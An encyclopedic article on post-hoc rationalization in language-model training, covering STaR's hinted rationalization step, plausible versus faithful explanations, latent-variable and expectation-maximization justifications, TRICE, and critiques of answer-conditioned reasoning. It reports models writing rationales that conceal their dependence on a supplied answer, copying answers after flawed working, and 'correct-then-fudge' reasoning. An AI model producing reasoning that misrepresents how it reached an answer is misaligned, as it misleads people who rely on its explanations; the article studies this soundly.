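# Post-hoc rationalization when a language model writes its reasoning from a known answer

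## How a model is made to write reasoning from a known answer

Post-hoc rationalization is reasoning text that justifies an answer fixed in advance and does not reflect how the answer would be reached. In language model training, the term refers to showing a model a question and its answer, having it write the steps in between, and then training it on those steps as if it had never seen the answer. Developers do this because they often have many questions with correct answers but very few written solutions. The best-known version is the rationalization step that Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022).

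A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by choosing one token after another. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, adjusting its parameters so that those texts become more probable. A model fine-tuned on questions followed by their answers learns to answer directly, while one fine-tuned on texts with step-by-step reasoning between the question and the answer learns to write reasoning first. This reasoning is called a rationale or a chain of thought.

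Rationales help on many tasks, but paying people to write thousands of them is expensive. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is cheaper, but models given only these examples generally do worse than models fine-tuned on a large set of answers without rationales. STaR was an attempt to generate a large set of rationales from a few worked examples and a large set of such answers.

### The loop

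Zelikman and colleagues started from GPT-J, a publicly available model with 6 billion parameters. They applied the method to addition, grade-school word problems and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with 9,741 training questions, each with five options. They wrote or borrowed about ten worked examples.

1. Put the worked examples in front of each question and have the model write a rationale and an answer.
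2. Keep the rationale if the answer is correct and throw it away if not. This is the answer filter.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a new rationale.
4. Apply the filter again, keeping the new rationale only if it ends in the correct answer.
5. Remove the hint from the questions in step 3, and pool these rationales with those from step 2.
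6. Fine-tune on the pool, starting from the original model and not from the previous round's. Zelikman and colleagues restart each time to avoid overfitting, that is, fitting the training texts too closely.
7. Use the newly trained model to write the next round's rationales, and stop when performance levels off.

Steps 3 to 5 are the rationalization stage. Nobody reads the rationales. The filter checks only the final answer, on the assumption that reasoning that ends in a correct answer is on average better than reasoning that doesn't. This assumption is safer for addition problems, where a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong sum, than for five-option questions, where a model will be right by luck about one time in five, whatever it wrote beforehand.

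### The grapes question

Zelikman and colleagues illustrate the hint with the CommonsenseQA question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" The hint is a single word in capitals beside the right option.

| | When the model writes | When the model trains |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where do you put your grapes just before checking out? | The same |
| Options | mouth; grocery cart (CORRECT); super market; fruit basket; fruit market | mouth; grocery cart; super market; fruit basket; fruit market |
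| Rationale and answer | Written with the mark in view | The same text, now the target to imitate |

The grapes rationale is that the answer should be where grocery items go before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense for holding them. It is one of the worked examples in the prompt, taken from earlier work on chain-of-thought prompting rather than written by GPT-J, and it shows how to write a rationale when the correct option is marked. The model then gets a new question, marked in the same way, and writes its own rationale. In the addition task, the hint is the correct sum, which is included in the prompt, and the model writes out the column-by-column working and then the sum again.

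An appendix to the paper contains ten randomly chosen hinted rationales that GPT-J wrote before any fine-tuning. Some are reasonable. Asked how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, with "bark" marked as the answer, the model wrote that dogs bark to communicate with each other. Other rationales are not reasonable. Asked where the courthouse of an American town is likely to be, with "center of town" marked, the model wrote that the answer must be a location where a courthouse is located, added that capital cities are the capitals of states, and concluded that the answer was the center of town. This rationale passes the filter even though nothing in it supports the conclusion and the remark about capital cities, if anything, favors another option, "capital city".

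So the filter is a much weaker test in step 4 than in step 2, because a model given the hint can copy the marked option, while a model without it has to reach the right option some other way, if only by luck. Zelikman and colleagues remark that many of the hinted rationales resemble template-matching more than reasoning, since they only claim that the answer must have some property and assert that the marked option has it. They also judge the hinted rationales to be about as good as those the same model wrote without hints, which were not very good either.

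### Why they added the step

A model that trains only on its own successes stops improving once it fails to solve anything new. The mathematics makes the reason plain. Write x for a question, r for a rationale and y for an answer. Zelikman and colleagues treat the model as one that first draws a rationale and then an answer that depends on it:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Here p(r | x) is the probability that the model writes rationale r when it sees only the question. Suppose each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer ŷ is correct and 0 if not. The direction in which to change the parameters so as to raise the expected reward is then the average, over the model's attempts, of

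1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x)

where the first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the second is the change that would make the attempt more probable. A failed attempt has a first factor of zero and contributes nothing. If the model fails a question every time, that question has no influence on training at all, and the hard questions, which have the most to teach, are the ones that drop out. The answer filter is this zero in practical form.

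Zelikman and colleagues tested the remedy of making more attempts at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random. This produced more answers that were correct but had incorrect reasoning behind them, and models trained on the results did worse than models trained on the unhinted loop alone. Ten attempts also take about ten times as long as one.

The hint changes the distribution from which the rationales come. The target is now the posterior p(r | x, y), the probability of each rationale given both the question and its answer. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the posterior "may be a better search space" because it favors rationales that lead to the correct answer. They offer this as an intuition and leave the connection to future work. The posterior is well defined by the two probabilities above, but adding "(CORRECT)" to the prompt doesn't guarantee that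 the model samples from it.

In the published runs, the step supplied a minority of the training material, with rationales for 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 0.5% of the word problems. Accuracy rose with the step on CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on the word problems.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation "plausible" if people find it convincing and "faithful" if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, one component of a system makes a decision and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text about it. The text may be convincing because it imitates good explanations, but nothing makes it reflect how the first component reached its decision. They think confusing the two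 properties is dangerous when much depends on the explanation, as when a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying reasons to be the model's own.

They therefore argue that people's ratings of explanations cannot establish faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only report whether the explanation convinces them. They also consider strict faithfulness practically unattainable and want researchers to measure degrees of it.

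In STaR, twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales by how well they justified the correct answer, and they were 30% more likely to rank the STaR-trained model's rationales above the original model's. This result measures plausibility, and it doesn't measure the effect of the rationalization step, because the trained model in this comparison was trained without it. Zelikman and colleagues write that it is easy to imagine a model settling on an answer at once and then producing a rationale to justify it, and that ensuring otherwise is "difficult, if not impossible".

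The difficulty is sharper for a rationale written with the answer in view, because we know part of what led the model to that answer. In the courthouse example, the model failed the question, then got it right when one option was marked. A faithful account of the second answer would have to mention the mark. Some models do write such accounts. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, used a descendant of STaR to train a model that sorts security alerts into malicious and benign. They found that its hinted rationales often amounted to the claim that the answer was correct because it was provided. These rationales disclosed their source but were useless for training. The researchers rewrote the prompt and had a second model discard any rationale that did not read like independent analysis, which favored plausible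 rationales over ones that disclosed their source.

It is a separate question whether the trained model's own rationales are faithful. The model is never given a marked answer and writes its reasoning first, so its answer may well depend on that reasoning, even if the texts it was trained on were written from known answers.

### Explanations written after the label

Before STaR, researchers trained models on explanations written by people who already knew the answer. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers pairs of sentences, each with a label for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and asked them to explain the label. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", labeled "contradiction", one worker wrote that holding a stick means using one's hands. A classifier that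 read only the explanations recovered the label 96.83% of the time.

Camburu and colleagues then trained models in both orders. One predicted the label first and then wrote an explanation. Its labels were right 83.96% of the time, the same as without explanations, but when its explanations for correctly labeled cases were checked by hand, only about 35% were correct. The other wrote the explanation first and derived the label from it alone. Accuracy fell to between 81% and 82%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64% in the best version. The comparison is not clean, since they tuned the label-first model for its labels and the other for its explanations, but it suggested that a model can explain its labels poorly without the labels becoming less accurate.

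Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) did something similar for CommonsenseQA in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They called it "reasoning" when a model explains first and answers afterwards, and "rationalization", the term STaR later adopted, when the answer comes first. They wrote that rationalizations could not count as commonsense reasoning but might make a model easier to interpret. The two kinds of output were often identical or nearly so, and people who read only the explanation guessed the answer 42% of the time in both cases. Jacovi and Goldberg cite this work as an example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), models that gave a label and then a rationale were about four to six points less accurate on the same questions than models that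 gave only the label.

In the "reasoning" arrangement, the crowdworkers who wrote the explanations had seen the correct option, but the model trained to imitate them had not. This mismatch between how a rationale is written and how it is used therefore existed in 2019, before STaR replaced the crowdworkers with the model itself.

### Present-day forms and the question they raise

Researchers now often call this practice reverse chain-of-thought generation. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as generating a coherent derivation from a question to an answer settled beforehand. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) includes it among several ways of making training text for small models and calls it "explained answer".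 The method in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) starts from a good finished text and searches for the plan that makes that text least surprising to the model. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a teacher model receives the solution and is rewarded for how well its explanation prepares a student model to predict that solution. In on-policy self-distillation, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model writes an attempt without seeing the reference solution, and a copy of the model that has read the solution scores the attempt token by token. How much of the solution's information reaches the trained model is disputed, since teachers without the solution often did as well in the audit *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026).

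All of these methods use the answer to produce a training signal for a model that will have to work without it. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting rationales reflect how the answer would be reached or only justify it, and about how much that matters for what the model learns. Zelikman and colleagues, with p(r | x, y), lean toward the view that the answer is evidence like any other, and that reasoning back from it is ordinary inference about which rationale is likely to be right. Peng and colleagues hold that seeing the answer leads the model to justify a conclusion instead of deriving it, and that students trained on such text pick up a confident, linear style that fails when the answer is unknown. A third view, close to the thinking behind rewarding teachers for their students' understanding, is that a rationale should be judged by what a model learns from it, and that it matters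 little whether its writer could see the answer.

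## The view that these rationales are sound inference

People who hold this view treat the rationale as a hidden variable, something that shaped the data but doesn't appear in them. A training set contains questions x and answers y but not the reasoning r that connects them. Statisticians infer hidden variables from everything they can observe, including what happened afterwards. Someone who finds the street wet in the morning can soundly infer that it rained in the night, even though the street got wet after the rain began. The answer to a question likewise comes after the reasoning but is evidence about which reasoning was right, so a method that ignores it wastes information.

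### The derivation

The most careful version of the argument comes from Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, who call their method TRICE. Their goal has nothing to do with hints. They want the model to give the correct answer with the highest possible probability, summed over every rationale it might write on the way. For one question, the quantity to raise is the logarithm of that probability:

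log p(y | x) = log Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

To raise it, one needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases it fastest. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of whatever is inside it, divided by whatever is inside it. The gradient of a probability is that probability times the gradient of its own logarithm. Together, the two rules give

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_r [ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x) ] · ∇ log [ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) ]

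By Bayes' rule, the first bracket is the posterior over rationales, p(r | x, y). So

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x, y) · ∇ log [ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) ]

Phan and colleagues then simplify. They treat the final answer as the last line of the rationale, so that p(y | x, r) is 1 if the rationale ends in the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, with no parameters to adjust. What remains is

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x, y) · ∇ log p(r | x)

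In words, the procedure is to sample rationales from the posterior, which depends on the answer, and change the model so that each one becomes more probable given the question alone. The goal of answering correctly is enough to justify writing rationales with the answer and training on them without it, which is the feature of the rationalization step that looks suspicious.

Statisticians call the resulting procedure expectation-maximization. It alternates between inferring the hidden variable with the current model and adjusting the model to fit what it inferred. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a proof that, under its assumptions, a round of such a procedure never worsens the objective. The inference is hard because summing over every text a model might write is infeasible. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language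 models* (2023) proposes training a separate sampler to match the posterior, then fine-tuning the model on its samples.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, draw on an observation from cognitive science that explaining a given answer is often easier for people than finding one, because they don't have to search in every direction. They took 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, had failed in all eight of its attempts, gave it the answers and asked it to derive the reasoning. For more than half of the questions, it produced reasoning that GPT-5, acting as judge, found logically coherent and free of signs that the writer had seen the answer. This supports the claim that models given the answer can write good-looking reasoning where models without it fail. But a judge that reads only the text can establish only that a rationale is plausible.

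### Where STaR fits

Rejection sampling is a simple way to draw from the posterior. The model writes rationales from the question alone, and only those that end in the correct answer are kept. The model writes r with probability p(r | x), and r is kept with probability p(y | x, r), so the kept rationales appear in proportion to the product of the two, as Bayes' rule requires. Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, describe this method as statistically correct and STaR as one round of it followed, on failure, by sampling from a prompt that contains the answer. STaR's training pool is therefore a mixture of two distributions, and this justification covers only the rationales written without the answer in the prompt.

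Phan and colleagues read STaR as "a kind of biased stochastic expectation-maximization algorithm" that gives too little weight to difficult questions when its rationalization step fails. The bias comes from the objective. STaR's derivation raises the probability of a correct answer, while theirs raises the logarithm of that probability, and the two gradients differ by a factor:

∇ p(y | x) = p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y | x)

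If two questions are otherwise alike, one that the model gets right 90% of the time therefore counts ninety times as much in STaR's version as one that it gets right 1% of the time. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, find the same tilt toward easy questions in other training methods that reward only correct answers. Phan and colleagues also object that STaR always takes the model's most probable text, which reduces variety, and that it trains for many steps on one fixed set of rationales, which the model memorizes. But they call the hint itself a minor difference from their own method.

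On this reading, the rationalization step corrects one bias by putting hard questions back into the training pool. When Phan and colleagues ran STaR on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks, the correction was incomplete because even with hints STaR had no valid rationale for almost 10% of the training questions. They do not closely examine whether rationalization introduces a bias of its own.

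Zelikman and colleagues suggest that this step in STaR "could be framed as an off-policy estimate" of the expected reward. An off-policy estimate measures how one sampler would do by using samples from another, as a pollster might estimate the views of a whole country from a survey that reached too many retired people. Here the sampler of interest is the model with only the question, and the samples come from the model with the hint. Such estimates normally weight each sample by how likely the sampler of interest was to produce it, relative to the sampler that did. STaR does not apply these weights, so every hinted rationale that passes the filter goes into fine-tuning at full weight.

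They also compare the rationalization step to problems where people know the final result but find it hard to derive a good justification. A chemist may know that a reaction works long before anyone can explain it, and that knowledge rules out many explanations. The comparison fairly explains why the search becomes easier. But chemists go on to test the proposed explanation itself, while STaR's filter only checks whether the text arrives at the known result.

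### A hinted model is a different sampler

The posterior p(r | x, y) depends on how often the model writes each rationale r without seeing the answer y, and how often each rationale leads to that answer. When the prompt contains the question x, then the answer and a request for reasoning, the model samples rationales from another distribution, q(r | x, y), which may be close to the posterior or far from it.

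An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a model can write only three kinds of rationale for some question. The first is a sound derivation, which it rarely finds but which nearly always leads to the right answer. The second is a vague restatement, like GPT-J's rationale about the courthouse. The third is a wrong line of reasoning, which the model usually takes and which almost never leads to the right answer.

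| Rationale | Written without the hint, p(r &#124; x) | Leads to the answer, p(y &#124; x, r) | Posterior share, p(r &#124; x, y) | Written with the hint, q(r &#124; x, y) | Correcting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 0.02 | 0.95 | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Vague restatement | 0.10 | 0.20 | 42% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Wrong line | 0.88 | 0.01 | 18% | 5% | 3.7 |

To get the posterior shares, multiply the first two columns of numbers, which gives 0.019, 0.020 and 0.0088, and divide each product by their sum. That sum, 0.0478, is also the model's chance of answering correctly without help. The hinted sampler writes the vague restatement nine times out of ten, because a restatement is the easiest text to produce when the model can see the answer. If the model then copies the marked answer, as a hinted model usually can, every rationale passes the filter.

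The correcting weight for each kind of rationale is its posterior share divided by its hinted share. To match the posterior, training would have to count each sound derivation about eight times and each vague restatement about half a time. The wrong line also needs a weight above 1, because it is so common without the hint that it produces a fair number of correct answers by luck. Without the weights, the training pool is 90% vague restatement.

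Uncorrected training could still help this model. If it learned to write rationales in the hinted proportions, and each kind still led to the answer as often as before, its accuracy would rise from about 5% to 23%. Learning the posterior proportions instead would raise it to 46%. So a gain in accuracy after training on hinted rationales is not evidence that the hinted model was sampling from the posterior.

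Some researchers nonetheless treat the two distributions as the same. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) argues explicitly that a well-trained language model with the answer in its prompt can act as an estimator of the posterior without further training. Its prompt asks for reasoning that "appears natural and self-derived", which is an instruction about how the text should look. Lin and colleagues write the hinted model and the posterior with the same symbol and apply Bayes' rule to it. But Bayes' rule relates the parts of a single joint distribution, in which the rationale comes first and the answer follows. When the prompt puts the answer before the rationale, the model's behavior need not agree with that joint distribution.

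Lee and colleagues defend a hinted sampler differently. They argue that because any true draw from the posterior must end in the correct answer, one can start from a broader sampler and keep only the texts that reach that answer. This filter removes texts that the posterior excludes altogether, but it doesn't correct the proportions of those that remain, which are the whole problem in the example. They also prove that fine-tuning on filtered samples raises a lower bound on the model's expected reward, whichever sampler produced them. The bound is tight when the sampler has the same distribution as the question-only model, but a hinted sampler is meant to differ from that model. They acknowledge that the hint creates a train-inference mismatch, which is the main objection of those who regard such rationales as mere justifications.

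### What happens when researchers apply the correction

Phan and colleagues tried this with an existing method, reweighted wake-sleep. A "guide" model that is given a hint writes several rationales for each question, each rationale receives a weight, and both the guide and the main model train on the weighted set. In some runs the rationales shrank until they were empty.

The models learn to write short texts because of how the weights are computed. A rationale's weight contains the ratio p(r | x) / q(r | x, y), which is a product with one factor for every token. Where the guide and the main model assign different probabilities, most factors are slightly below 1, balanced by rare large ones. A long text multiplies many factors below 1 together, so in a small sample the short texts get the most weight.

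Careful tuning could sometimes prevent this, but the guide then learned to write almost the same reasoning as the main model, which did not have the answer, and to add the correct answer at the end. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The guide calculated a total cost of $130,000 and a new value of $120,000, concluded that the profit was minus $10,000, and then gave the correct answer, 70,000. The main model made the same mistake but gave minus 10,000, the result of its calculation.

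They also measured this over a whole run. The guide's text diverged from the main model's by about 0.61 nats (a unit of information) up to the final answer, and by about 42.5 nats in the answer itself. They concluded that the guide was just copying the answer, not reasoning backwards from it. This is a serious finding because the view they were developing depends on a model's ability to infer the reasoning from the result, although it concerns only one way of training a guide.

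Later researchers had the same problem with longer texts. Zhou and colleagues strictly distinguish the hinted sampler from the true posterior, and their training objective is lower than the true log-probability of a correct answer by the divergence between the two. They note that the weights vary wildly because a modern reasoning trace can contain thousands of tokens. If each token is just 1% more probable under the hinted sampler than under the question-only model, the ratio of a 1,000-token trace's question-only probability to its hinted probability is about 1 to 21,000.

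To fix this, they take the ratio's geometric mean per token, which is 0.99 here. They accept that this introduces some bias, and the bias can be large. In the three-rationale example, with 100 tokens per rationale, the softened weights would produce a mix of about 21% sound derivations and 79% vague restatements, compared with 40% and 42% in the posterior. That is still much better than the uncorrected 5% and 90%. The improvement comes almost entirely from the other factor in their weight, which they estimate by letting the model continue from the rationale without the hint and counting how often it reaches a correct answer. The house-flipping rationale would score low on this factor.

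They also train the hinted sampler in a way that partly answers the objection. The question-only model makes several attempts at each question, and the sampler learns to reproduce them with weights that depend on how often each attempt leads to a correct answer, so it learns to imitate the model's own successes. But when no attempt at a question succeeds, the sampler has nothing to imitate, and those are the questions for which people wanted the hint.

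Improving the hinted sampler also may not improve the model people will use, which sees only the question. Methods of this family usually include a penalty that keeps the answer-conditioned distribution close to the question-only one, but *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) warns that the penalty does not guarantee this improvement.

### How TRICE uses the hint

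Phan and colleagues gave up on correcting the hinted sampler and arranged matters so that its influence fades. TRICE works as follows.

1. For every training question, write one rationale with a prompt that may state the correct answer, and store it.
2. Pick a batch of questions and have the current model write a new rationale for each from the question alone.
3. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, put it in place of the stored one. If not, leave the stored one where it is.
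4. Adjust the model so that the stored rationales become more probable given the question alone. Leave out any question whose stored rationale is wrong.
5. Return to step 2 with the adjusted model.

Step 3 is a case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution that one cannot sample directly. They repeatedly revise a current sample by a rule that leaves the target distribution unchanged. The rule here accepts a new rationale r′ in place of the old r with probability

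min { 1, p(y | x, r′) / p(y | x, r) }

When these probabilities can only be 0 or 1 and the stored rationale is correct, the rule accepts a new rationale exactly when it is correct. In the long run, the distribution of such a chain doesn't depend on its starting rationale, so that rationale can come from any source, including a hinted prompt, without a correcting weight.

The full version of TRICE also learns from wrong attempts. It makes each new wrong attempt less probable and the stored one more probable, and does so more strongly as the model's success rate rises. TRICE ended with higher accuracy than STaR on both benchmarks that Phan and colleagues used.

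Hinted rationales last longest on the hardest questions. The expected number of attempts before a replacement is 1 / p(y | x), which would be about 21 in the three-rationale example. Most BIG-Bench Hard tasks had 150 training questions, and the training schedule returned to each one roughly a hundred times. If the model solved a question only once in a thousand attempts, the hinted rationale would have only about a one-in-ten chance of ever being replaced, unless the model got better at that question during training.

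Phan and colleagues made the best formal case for inferring rationales from answers, but on GSM8K, one of their two benchmarks, they chose not to show the model the answers when it wrote its initial rationales. Starting from rationales written with the answer in the prompt led to slower progress and worse results on these grade-school word problems, and they suspected that seeing the answer sometimes encourages "untrustworthy explanations".

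### What a higher likelihood guarantees

If the rationales are samples from the posterior, the only guarantee is that the gradient above points toward a higher probability of the correct answer on the training questions. A particular rationale may still not derive the answer. In the example, even perfect samples from the posterior would be 42% vague restatement and 18% wrong reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer.

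In their discussion of STaR, Phan and colleagues point out that a model reaches a global optimum of the objective if it has memorized, for each training question, one rationale that ends in the correct answer. The quality of the reasoning doesn't matter. A model that had learned to write only vague restatements followed by the correct answers would score as well on the training set as one that had learned to derive those answers.

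A defender of the view can reply that repeated rounds of training favor good reasoning. Suppose training changes only how often the model writes each kind of rationale, and each kind still leads to the answer as often as before. If the model in the example learned the posterior shares and then went through a second round, the sound derivation would rise from 40% to about 82% and the vague restatement would fall to about 18%, because the sound derivation leads to the answer more often.

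This reply is good as far as the supposition holds. But STaR's training texts include the answer after the rationale, so fine-tuning also raises p(y | x, r), the probability of the correct answer given whatever reasoning precedes it. Once a model has learned to write the correct option after a vague restatement, vague restatements also lead reliably to the correct answer, and their share of the rationales stops falling. Much then depends on whether the learned habits carry over to new questions, where memorized answers don't help.

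Lin and colleagues' proof that the answer improves the reasoning has the same scope. They define the utility of a rationale, s(r), as the probability that the model gives the reference answer after it, and write μ for its average when the model sees only the question. The average under the posterior is then

μ + Var(s) / μ

which can't be less than μ, since a variance is never negative. In the example it takes the average from about 5% to 46%. The proof is correct, but "high-utility reasoning" in it means reasoning after which the answer is likely, and a text that merely announces the answer would have the highest utility of all.

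For any other measure of quality, the result needs an extra assumption. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) assumes that, among the rationales a model would write from the question alone, better ones do not tend to make the correct answer less likely (formally, the covariance between quality and the likelihood of the correct answer is not negative). This is reasonable for most questions, and it holds in the example, where the share of sound derivations rises from 2% to 40%.

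This view fails when the reference answer is doubtful. One CommonsenseQA question has Billy buying coffee while he waits for his wife to arrive from France, and asks where he might have been. The options include an airport and a train station, and the dataset counts the train station as correct, which Zelikman and colleagues find surprising. Most sensible reasoning leads to the airport, so conditioning on the official answer makes that reasoning less likely. A model trained with a variant of STaR that included some hinted examples wrote that the airport is a place where people can wait for flights, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station."

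Phan and colleagues give similar examples from the model trained with TRICE. In one, a fruit stand's loquats are the cheapest fruit and its plums cost less than its apples. The model wrote that apples cost more than plums but less than loquats, which contradicts the question, and then correctly chose the plums as second-most expensive. They found such cases much less often on word problems, where the right number is hard to guess, than on multiple-choice tasks. They report that these flaws did not seem to stop the model from improving on most tasks, but they did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning.

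## The view that they are only justifications

Critics of the practice would expect contradictions like those in the train-station and loquat rationales. They argue that a model that can see the answer doesn't need to work it out, so it writes whatever makes the answer look reasonable, and the contradictions are cases where it did this badly. A model trained on these rationales then learns to imitate a writer that already knew the answer, which the trained model won't know when it has to solve a problem. The critics also doubt that the answer filter can catch this.

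### Knowing the destination

The critics' first argument is the train-inference mismatch. The more a rationale depends on the answer its writer saw, the less it resembles what the trained model, or student, could write from the question alone. Peng and colleagues call the confident, linear style that students pick up from such text "destination-aware" and "non-exploratory". They expect students to fail worst on questions unlike those in training, where familiar patterns don't help.

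A well-posed question gives the student enough information to derive the answer, but the student still has to derive it. To reproduce an answer-conditioned rationale exactly, it would have to work out the answer before writing the first word and then write the justification, which is post-hoc rationalization. If it can't do that, it can still imitate the rationale's style, and so learn to sound like a writer who knows the answer.

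Suppose a model is asked to factor 8,633 and is given the answer, 89 × 97. It might write: "Try 89. Since 89 × 97 = 8,633, the factors are 89 and 97." Every statement is true and the conclusion follows, but 89 is the twenty-fourth prime, and someone testing the primes in order would reject twenty-three others first. The rationale leaves out this search, which is the part a student model needs. A student trained on many such texts learns to state a factor without learning how to find it.

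Defenders reply that people often find proofs backwards, and that a justification can be a valid derivation. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that knowing the answer lets a model reverse-engineer a solution, or judge whether each step makes the conclusion more likely. In the same example, a writer who knows that 8,633 = 89 × 97 might notice that both factors are equally far from 93. The writer could then explain that the square root of 8,633 is just under 93, that 93² − 8,633 = 16 = 4², and that the factors are therefore 93 − 4 and 93 + 4. The writer used the answer to find this method, but a student could follow it without knowing the answer and could use it on other numbers.

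A rationale written backwards can still be good if a solver without the answer would have had grounds for choosing each step. The comparison with proofs is less helpful than it looks. Anyone asked to prove a statement is given that statement and may work back from it, but most training questions for language models ask for an unknown answer.

Peng and colleagues' main evidence for the harm comes from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. They took 100,000 user requests from a chatbot comparison site, had one large model write reference answers and another write reasoning while seeing those answers, and trained smaller models on the result. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME before this training and 33.3% after it. The 32-billion-parameter version fell from 73.3% to 56.7%. Peng and colleagues take the smaller model's drop as a sign that such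 rationales teach harmful habits rather than merely failing to help.

They also acknowledge that the training data contained no mathematics comparable to competition problems, which could by itself make a model worse at mathematics. The AIME comparison includes no model trained on rationales written for the same requests without seeing the answer, so it cannot separate this cause from the effect of knowing the answer. Their best method for reducing dependence on the answer recovered only about 30% of the smaller model's loss.

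A smaller experiment does include an answer-blind comparison. It used 16,000 requests and a test of open-ended tasks. Rationales that the teacher model wrote from the question alone led to a score of 45.2, against 44.0 for rationales written with the answer in view. With another teacher, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Peng and colleagues expect the mismatch to do less harm on such tasks, where many responses are acceptable, so these small differences don't refute the larger claim about questions with a single right answer.

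They also tried to test directly whether seeing the answer narrows the range of reasoning. For each question they sampled five rationales with the answer and five without, and compared how varied the two sets were. The ratios were so erratic that they decided not to rank the methods by them. The average was far above 1, which at face value would mean that the rationales written with the answer were more varied. "Non-exploratory" is therefore a plausible description of the style, but this measurement does not support it. Their other measures, which concern anchoring, give a clearer result.

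### The answer filter after a hint

The answer filter is useful only to the extent that bad reasoning leads to wrong answers. If a quarter of a model's rationales are sound, and sound ones reach the right answer 95% of the time, then the quality of the training pool depends on how often the unsound ones also reach the right answer.

| Situation | Unsound rationales that pass | Sound share of the pool |
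|---|---|---|
| Addition, no hint | 1% | 97% |
| Five options, random guessing | 20% | 61% |
| Five options, guessing with simple heuristics | 30% | 51% |
| True or false | 50% | 39% |
| Any task, if the model always copies the hint | 100% | 25% |

Zelikman and colleagues give the 20% and 30% figures for CommonsenseQA, where a heuristic such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question beats random choice without any reasoning. The other percentages are assumptions. In the last row, every rationale passes, sound or not, so the filter does not improve the pool. Zelikman and colleagues report that even on addition problems, incorrect working was less likely to lead to a wrong sum when the model had the hint.

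A model can also write reasoning that leads to a wrong answer it has been given. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic examples of students' errors for testing tutoring software, so they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a problem with a student's wrong answer and asked for one plausible mistake that would lead there. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the student answered 4. The model set up the equation correctly and found 10, then wrote that because Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package must have held 10 − 6 = 4.

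Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge" and have a second model give such texts the lowest score for realism. A filter that checked only for the requested answer would have kept this one. Unlike STaR's hint, the prompt asked for a mistake, but the case still shows that readers can infer little about the rest of a text from its final line when the writer knew in advance what that line had to be.

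They also remove the final answer and have another model continue from the reasoning, to see whether it reaches the same answer. This is a better test than the answer filter, but a capable model can solve the problem itself instead of following the reasoning. In a test on flawed student solutions, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to follow the student's logic, but it gave the correct answer about 70% of the time and the student's answer only 22% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter model they trained for this task did best, matching the student's answer 70% of the time.

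*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, including Zelikman, 2023) measured what a weak filter does to STaR's loop. The paper introduced a tool called LogicGuide. The model first translates a problem's assumptions into formal logic, and a theorem-proving program then lists the inferences that follow from them. Whenever the model draws a formal conclusion, it has to choose one from the list.

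They used LLaMA 13B, an openly available model, and PrOntoQA, a set of problems that each give rules such as "Every wumpus is feisty" and a statement to judge true or false. In each of two rounds, the model attempted 200 problems and trained on its successes, and they then tested it on new problems.

- Without the tool, training on every rationale that ended in the right answer gave no meaningful improvement.
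- With the tool, training on every rationale that ended in the right answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round. Some of these rationales still ended in a lucky guess after a few valid steps.
- With the tool, training only on solutions whose answers the tool had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

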